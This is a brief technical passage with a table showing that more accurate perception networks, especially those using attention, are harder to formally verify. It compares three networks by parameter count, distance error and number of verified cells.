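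More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues tried three perception networks on the colour images, with about 10 GPU-hours for each. Two of them use *attention*, which lets each part of an image influence how the network processes the others. Attention is common in modern vision networks, but verification tools still bound it poorly.

| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells verified |
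|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Large, with attention | 1,730,000 | 0.17 m | 10 |
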